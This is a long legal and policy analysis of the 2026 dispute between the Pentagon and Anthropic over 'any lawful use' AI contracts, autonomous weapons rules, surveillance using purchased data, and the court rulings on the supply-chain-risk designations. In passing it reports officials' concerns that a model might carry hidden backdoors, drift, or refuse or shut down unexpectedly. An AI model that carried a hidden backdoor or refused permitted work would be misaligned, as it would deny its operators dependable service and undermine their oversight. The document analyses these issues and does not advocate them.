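On June 5 President Trump extended the policy beyond the Pentagon to the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work. The White House memorandum that did so, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not contain the words "any lawful use". Its main rule about suppliers addresses their ability to interfere with AI systems, rather than the uses their policies forbid. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or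 materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule clearly covers a remote off switch. Whether it covers a usage policy is less clear, because a written promise cannot physically prevent anyone from using a model. The grammar is also ambiguous, and if "knowledge and approval" applies only to modification, no company may keep the ability to block a use, even with the government's consent. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agreement, under which the company says it runs its own safety system and can end the contract. A copy of Claude on a classified network would comply with the rule more easily, because Anthropic cannot access it.

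NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes subcontractors, as Anthropic was under Palantir. Breaking Defense summarized the order as requiring agencies to drop any company that tries to restrict government use of its AI. The text is somewhat narrower, since one refusal to sign a contract is hardly a repeated pattern. An administration could still argue that insisting on the same restrictions in several contracts amounts to one.

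Agencies may terminate a contract for default or for convenience. A supplier in default has broken the contract and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. Termination for convenience requires no fault, and the government normally pays for work already done. Holding the government to agreed terms is not a default, so an agency would presumably have to terminate for convenience.

Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires the relationship. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 lists testing, sharing intelligence about threats, and "operational imperatives" as possible grounds, but does not say whether an agency may renew a waiver when it expires. Breaking Defense noted that the exception could allow the National Security Agency (NSA) to keep using Anthropic's Mythos.

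The administration defends these rules partly on grounds of reliability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents them as a way to give personnel secure and reliable systems while preserving clear lines of accountability under the constitutional chain of command. A soldier who relies on a tool has good reason to object if a company can turn it off. NSPM-11 also cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until October 3 to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. They do not appear to have published the result of that review, though the Pentagon had been adding suppliers since May.

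According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the rule on disabling systems settles who controls a deployed model, on the government's terms, but leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI published excerpts from its February 2026 agreement and added to them on March 2. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Under the weapons clause, the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit applies only if such a requirement exists. The clause also repeats Directive 3000.09's requirement for rigorous testing.

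The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause required the Pentagon to follow the Constitution, two statutes and an executive order when handling private information, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of that information. Critics pointed out that constrained monitoring could still cover many people. The March addition says the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the Pentagon understands this ban to include deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies.

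Google has not published its April 2026 agreement. The Information reported that the agreement permits any lawful government purpose and includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

| Subject | OpenAI's published excerpts | Google's terms, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
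| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law or policy requires human control | Not intended, and should not be used, without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Domestic mass surveillance not intended, subject to the same words about oversight |
| Company's role | Runs its safety system and can end the contract for a breach | No veto over lawful operations; must help adjust safety filters on request |

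Google's wording is weaker. "Not intended for" describes a product, and "should not" in a contract is usually advice, since lawyers write "shall not" to impose a duty. OpenAI obtained a prohibition, at least on surveillance, but the clause opens with a statement that it is consistent with applicable law, so the Pentagon could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

Neither company has released a full contract, so outsiders can't check the definitions, the remedies for a breach or which clauses take precedence in a conflict. Even less is public about the other companies in the May announcement.

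### A weapon that picks its own targets

Suppose the Army wants a drone that uses a commercial AI model to search an area, identify enemy vehicles and attack them without human approval. No US statute or treaty specifically bans such a weapon, so whether this use is permitted depends on Directive 3000.09 and the general law of armed conflict.

The directive, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The drone fits that definition, but the directive regulates such weapons rather than prohibiting them. Its central rule requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that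 this phrase has never had a clear definition. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target before launching the drone may be exercising enough judgment, even if no person sees the vehicle before the strike.

The directive's procedures are more demanding than that rule. Senior officials must review the weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Testers must show that it works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Some weapons are exempt from senior review, such as supervised systems that defend ships against missiles arriving too fast for a person to react. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, although hacking is one of the things commercial models do best.

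The law of armed conflict binds the military whatever the Pentagon's policy says. An attacker must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. In the Pentagon's view, these duties fall on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon. The commander therefore has to judge whether using this drone in this place is likely to comply with the law. Launching it against a column of tanks in an empty desert could well be lawful, but launching it over a crowded city would not be if it could not reliably distinguish an army truck from a delivery truck.

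Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. The government can reasonably reply that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful, so a permission for "any lawful use" does not cover it. But the law does not set an acceptable error rate, and "any lawful use" leaves that judgment to the department. The developer knows a lot about where its model fails, but under this term it can only advise the department.

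Commercial language models seem more likely to recommend targets than to fly drones. If a person approves each recommendation, the weapon does not count as an autonomous system, and the directive does not say how long that person must spend reviewing it or what evidence they must see. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may therefore exercise less judgment than a commander who sends one autonomous drone into a desert. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updating the definitions.

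NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. A 2023 statute requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. The delay affects contracts as well as weapons, because OpenAI's clause depends on what "Department policy" requires.

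### Profiles built from purchased data

Many phone apps collect their users' locations and sell them, directly or through advertising networks, to data brokers, which are companies that combine such records and resell them. The government can buy these records. Each one usually identifies only a phone, but the phone's location each night reveals a home address, and public records link that address to a name. An analyst can do this for a few people in an afternoon, while an AI model could do it for millions and add their purchases, web browsing and contacts.

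Several laws look as if they should forbid this, but each leaves room for it:

- The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. The police in that case had demanded the records, and the Court did not rule on buying them.
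- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government. It does not stop them from selling some records to a broker, or stop the broker from selling those to the government.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires court orders for certain kinds of interception and search. Buying an existing database generally isn't one of them.
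- The Privacy Act of 1974 makes agencies give public notice of many collections of personal records and limits records about people's speech and religion. It has broad exceptions for intelligence and law enforcement, and it does not require a warrant.

The Pentagon has relied on such gaps before. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this. It said its staff had searched the data on Americans five times in two and a half years. The NSA, which is also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in a letter published in 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, though not the content of their messages.

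The executive branch's rules are stricter about purpose. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon manual that implements it allow defense intelligence agencies to collect information about Americans only for an authorized mission, such as foreign intelligence or protection against spies. Agencies may not collect it solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. Profiles of every adult in the country, kept in case they became useful, would be hard to justify under these rules. Profiles of everyone who had visited a foreign embassy might be much easier to justify. The manual also counts information that anyone can buy as "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect.

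On the government's reading, then, an agency with an intelligence purpose can probably buy the data and have a model assemble the profiles without a warrant. The best argument against this comes from *Carpenter*, where the Court was troubled that location records reveal a person's whole pattern of life, including family, political and religious ties. An AI-built profile reveals much more, and a future court could extend the *Carpenter* reasoning to purchased data. Until one does, "lawful" covers much of what Anthropic meant by mass surveillance.

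NSPM-11 does not close the gap, because it bars the national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but leaves authorized and lawful surveillance unaffected. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Like most such documents, the memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. OpenAI's March language goes further as written because it names purchased data. But it bans only intentional surveillance, so a user who collects Americans' data while looking for a foreign target might not violate it.

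### Which law applies, and who interprets it

If a contract permits "any lawful use" and gives no date, "lawful" most naturally means lawful at the time of use. The contract then permits fewer uses when Congress bans something and more when the government repeals a restriction. The developer bears the risk of both changes without signing a new agreement.

Restrictions set by the executive branch can disappear quickly. In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25. Its accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, and required a human role in decisions about using nuclear weapons. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, NSPM-11 revoked the memorandum and its associated guidance. Some of the prohibited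 conduct would still violate the Constitution, but other uses that government policy prohibited in 2025 could be permitted in 2026 under an identical contract.

OpenAI says it has avoided this problem because its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". If the Pentagon agrees by contract to follow the 2023 version of a directive, it remains bound even if the directive is repealed. But the published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09 where it repeats the testing requirement, but it gives no date for the "Department policy" in the clause on human control or for the Pentagon's intelligence directives. Holding the Pentagon to the 2023 directive would also preserve that directive's gaps, since it never required a person to approve each attack.

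Tying a contract to the law as of a fixed date does not exempt either side from stricter laws passed later. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' location data, the Pentagon would have to obey, regardless of its contract with OpenAI.

The government's lawyers interpret the law first. Military lawyers advise commanders, the Pentagon's general counsel settles disagreements within the department, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal employees not to advance an interpretation of the law that contradicts his or the attorney general's. The law a developer relies on may also be less binding than it looks. OpenAI's contract cites Executive Order 12333 as one of its authorities, but in 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed Justice Department legal opinions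 under which a president may depart from an executive order without publicly amending it.

Courts can overrule these lawyers, but only if someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Judges have also been reluctant to review military targeting. A developer could sue over its own contract, but it would first have to find out how its AI was being used.

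The NSA's collection of phone records shows the risk of relying on "lawful" as a limit. From 2006 the agency collected records of most Americans' calls under a statute that let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that every record was relevant because some might be, and judges on a secret court repeatedly agreed. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the program in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized it, and Congress then ended the program. An AI supplier under an "any lawful use" contract would have had no ground to object during those nine years. The government can reply that the courts and Congress did eventually correct the error, and that the companies involved had been no better at stopping the program, since most had complied with the orders in silence.

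### Congress and the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress could change what "lawful" means in every contract at once. Its earlier laws on autonomous weapons mostly required the Pentagon to report what it was doing. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill, which it finished on June 10. The text mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also draws on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, whose aim was to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure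 'ultimate human responsibility'*, reported. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would:

- put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute, along with the directive's review process;
- require human operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control;
- require records of the data and logic that a system used to select targets;
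- set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses;
- ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These requirements would matter for the drone that hunts vehicles on its own. If enemy jamming cut its radio link, nobody could supervise or stop it, so the Army might have to show that a built-in fail-safe met the law. A statute would also be beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority, and a defense secretary could not revise it. But the draft accepts lethal autonomous weapons in principle and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. It also assigns a large amount of new testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds.

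The draft would do less about profiles built from purchased data. The Arms Control Association finds the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, was still urging Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put robust limits into the final act.

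The bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. House leaders had arranged to attach a disputed voting law to it before sending it to the Senate (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

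The House and Senate have to agree on one text, and the House could insist on dropping or weakening the Senate committee's AI rules. On December 7, senators were preparing to release a version of the bill in a large year-end package, while House Republican leaders wanted to deal with government funding first and perhaps take up the defense bill a week later, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

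## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses

A developer that wants limits stricter than the law has to write them into its contracts. A government that dislikes those limits can buy from another company, end its existing contracts with the developer, or exclude the developer from military work as a supply-chain risk. The most severe response is to order the developer to supply its product anyway. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply its product, then excluded it under two different laws. One court has struck down the first exclusion, and another has upheld the second.

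### Buying elsewhere and ending a contract

The Supreme Court confirmed in 1940 that the US government may choose its suppliers and set its terms much as a private buyer may. Although the Pentagon must by law give preference to commercial products, it does not have to accept a license that fails to meet its needs.

Ending a contract is nearly as easy, because the government can terminate for convenience. If the government gets a model through an integrator, as it got Claude through Palantir, officials have to act through the integrator's contract, which takes more work but no special authority.

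The Constitution is the main limit on both powers. In 1996 the Supreme Court sided with a Kansas trash hauler who said his county had ended his contract because he criticized its officials. The government normally may not punish a contractor for speaking on public affairs, although judges weigh the speech against the government's interests as a buyer. During Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no, and Lin wrote that the law already rules this out.

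### Exclusion as a supply-chain risk

The government usually keeps a company out of federal work altogether by suspending or debarring it. The normal grounds are fraud or a serious failure to perform, and the company can contest them. Holding out for different contract terms is not a ground for either.

Separate laws let officials designate a supplier a supply-chain risk without first proving misconduct. Congress passed them to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of sensitive systems. The Pentagon used two of them against Anthropic.

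| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Agencies' information technology more broadly |
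| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The older law also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress which milder measures it considered. Both exclusions can cover subcontractors, so the Pentagon can keep a model out of an integrator's product even if it has no direct contract with the developer.

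The older law is narrower because it refers to an "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The 2018 law refers to "any person", which can more easily include an American company.

The older law also protects some decisions from court review. An analysis on Lawfare argued that this protection might cover only decisions to withhold information, and that it could not cover an action the statute never authorized. The protection did not stop Anthropic from going to court.

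### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before their other work. Each order must serve the national defense, and the president must find the company capable of performing it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Pentagon gives priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, but most go to willing suppliers and only move military work ahead of other orders. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

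Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but did not, so no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to supply an AI model without its restrictions. The answer probably depends on which restriction the government wants to remove.

The government's case would be strongest if it asked only for Claude Gov without the contractual limits, because Anthropic already had that model and could clearly deliver it. Anthropic could cite Commerce Department rules that let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", since its terms for the Pentagon had always included the two limits. But the phrase may cover only matters such as price and delivery, and the rules let the department require a supplier to accept the order anyway.

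An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain requests would be harder to defend. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could argue that an unrestricted Claude is a different product. The government could point to two precedents. Makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide US forces sprayed in Vietnam, told the Supreme Court that the government had used the Defense Production Act to make them produce it to a military formula. In 2020 President Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which it had never sold. But Agent Orange was a mixture of chemicals already on the market, and General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators. Neither case involved a company redesigning its main product against its will.

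Anthropic could also argue that choosing a model's values is a form of speech, which the government may not compel. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone without Apple's help, so the courts never settled the question.

Even a valid order might not get the government what it wanted. Reluctant researchers could resign, and if they stayed, the government would have trouble telling whether they had done their best work. Officials who already worry about hidden flaws in a model would have more reason to worry if they had forced its maker to build it.

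### From the talks to the ultimatum

The dispute grew out of talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic in the fall of 2025 about expanding the military's use of Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for office work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4 to March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

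In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that the limits reflected the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic warned, for instance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. The company also objected on principle, saying that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". So the Pentagon could fairly conclude that the disagreement would continue even if Claude became more reliable.

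Both sides argued in public while the talks went on. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memo in January and said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. The private emails remained polite, though both men complained about the "noise" in the press.

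Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The only detailed account in the record comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He did not describe Claude as insecure or compromised. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

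On February 26 Amodei refused in a public statement, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

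A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of "duplicity" and of trying to seize veto power over military operations. He also ordered anyone doing business with the US military not to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the order would have stopped a military aircraft maker from using Claude to write advertisements.

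Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the housing finance agency's director announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff were told to remove the company as a subcontractor. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

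The formal reasons came after the announcements. Michael completed a four-page memo on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice the next day. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the determination itself until March 19, ten days after it sued.

On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defense companies. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, dates the removal order to March 6.)

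### The government's reasons and Anthropic's replies

Michael's memo described a risk that had grown during the negotiations, from a "potentially manageable" business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat".

Michael also objected on technical grounds. He called Claude a "black box" whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and warned that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors and might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. Anthropic replied with its evidence that it cannot access or change a deployed model. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

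That concession made trust central to the case, because a buyer whose tests cannot find every hidden flaw has to rely partly on the maker's good faith. Michael wrote that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity, had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The government later also cited Amodei's leaked internal memo, which accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about OpenAI's deal. Lin noted that nothing in the record suggested officials knew of the memo when they made the designation.

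Officials responsible for soldiers' lives can reasonably worry about a supplier's intentions without proof of sabotage. But Anthropic's conduct was weak evidence that it planned to interfere secretly. A company that intended to sabotage its model would do better to sign the contract quietly than to announce its objections. Anthropic had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

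The last reason was the claimed veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that supplies a vital system and reserves control over its lawful uses creates operational uncertainty. Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

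Anthropic answered that it had never tried to restrict use in individual cases. Limits written in advance differ from a veto over each operation, and the Pentagon's contractors had accepted such limits. The government's argument is stronger against Anthropic's reported offer to consider exceptions by phone.

### Two rulings on the same events

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

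Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a risk, which she read as covering covert acts and hacking, not open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary just because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The appeals court, applying the law that says "any person", found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. The majority relied less on the idea that Anthropic might interfere with a deployed model than on the restrictions the company trains into Claude, so the evidence that Anthropic has no off switch does not defeat its reasoning. Katsas took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

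The argument would also apply to every other leading developer, though, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks would apply to ChatGPT or Gemini. The majority saw the dispute over Anthropic's contractual limits as the difference.

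Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the harm was retaliation for that speech.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning at length. The majority noted that Anthropic had promoted AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an agreement in July 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term. Katsas acknowledged the harsh language in Hegseth's post but concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

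Lin thought the officials' words showed the opposite. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. She also pointed to a filing in which the government described a danger of hidden changes that existed whatever the Pentagon's contractual rights. If the danger existed either way, she reasoned, accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic the punishment.

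The timing does not show whether the Pentagon was reacting to a contract decision or a public statement, because Anthropic's refusal on February 26 was both. The majority's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon could tolerate Anthropic's general views on AI safety. But the passages about the press in Michael's memo are hard to explain if the Pentagon cared only about the contract.

**Whether the process was fair.** Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic its reasons and a chance to answer before acting, because there was no evidence of an emergency. Anthropic could then have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled deployed models. She relied partly on an August decision by the D.C. Circuit, which required notice before the Pentagon could list Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit panel in Anthropic's case found that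 prompt notice after the decision and a fair chance to contest it were enough. The 2018 law expressly lets an agency delay notice for an urgent national security need.

Lin found other faults in how the Pentagon had used the older law. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, and six identical letters to Congress lacked the required explanation. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for AI risks. The government argued that any errors were harmless.

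She also found the claim of danger hard to reconcile with the rest of the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defense only days before calling it a threat. A buyer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. It is harder to explain why Michael would seek a new contract with a company he believed might sabotage its product.

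Dissenting, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the 2018 law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim, Reason reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she found Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a risk, but this is apparently a mistake, since that view would have supported the majority. Her dissent also fits her remarks at the hearing, where, Axios reported, she said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the decision "a spectacular overreach by the department".

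### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different government actions. Lin's covers the designation under the older law, Trump's order as federal agencies carried it out, and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute supported that ban. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Lin could not overturn Anthropic's exclusion under that law, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the actions she ruled on.

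The practical result is much the same as in April, when the appeals court declined to suspend the second exclusion while the case continued. MeriTalk explained then that Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

In that April order, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. All three judges, including Henderson, took part. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

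Neither court questioned the military's freedom to use another vendor. Lin's March injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and switch to other models by lawful means. Much of her reasoning rests on the difference between a government walking away from a deal, as any buyer can, and using its wider powers to make an example of a company. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the academic law blog Notice & Comment, similarly contrasted the designation with winding down the relationship.

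The government's best reply is that ordinary procurement powers do not handle subcontractors well. The Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude directly and still receive it inside another company's software. Lin answered that Michael's memo never gave this as a reason and that existing procurement rules seemed able to handle risky subcontractors. Still, it is a plausible reason for Congress to let the government exclude a supplier, and Claude did reach the military through another company's software.

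The government seems to have used its simplest power, canceling contracts, less than its other powers. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government argued in the California case that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

### The unfinished appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. More broadly, the company warned that American businesses could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit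 Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Two commentaries on the ruling support parts of that argument. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key words when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The law still requires an agency to make written findings, consider milder measures and face review in court. How much those requirements restrain a secretary depends on how closely judges examine the findings.

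The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could still rule for the Pentagon after rehearing Anthropic's case.

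In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment too, but it is unclear whether it has. If the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's finding of retaliation and the D.C. ruling stands, two appeals courts will have drawn opposite conclusions about the government's motives, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to step in.

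### Mythos and the removal of Claude

The government kept working with Anthropic while it defended the designations. On April 7 the company announced a project to use its new Mythos model for cyber defense. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before the release and later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to press reports cited in the California case, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had started deploying it.

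The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model, Mythos, while the department was removing the company's older ones. Lin observed that the government offered no evidence to explain this. Michael had called the company itself hostile in his memo, and that objection would apply to Mythos too, even if officials reasonably thought that using a model to find software flaws was less dangerous than relying on it in combat.

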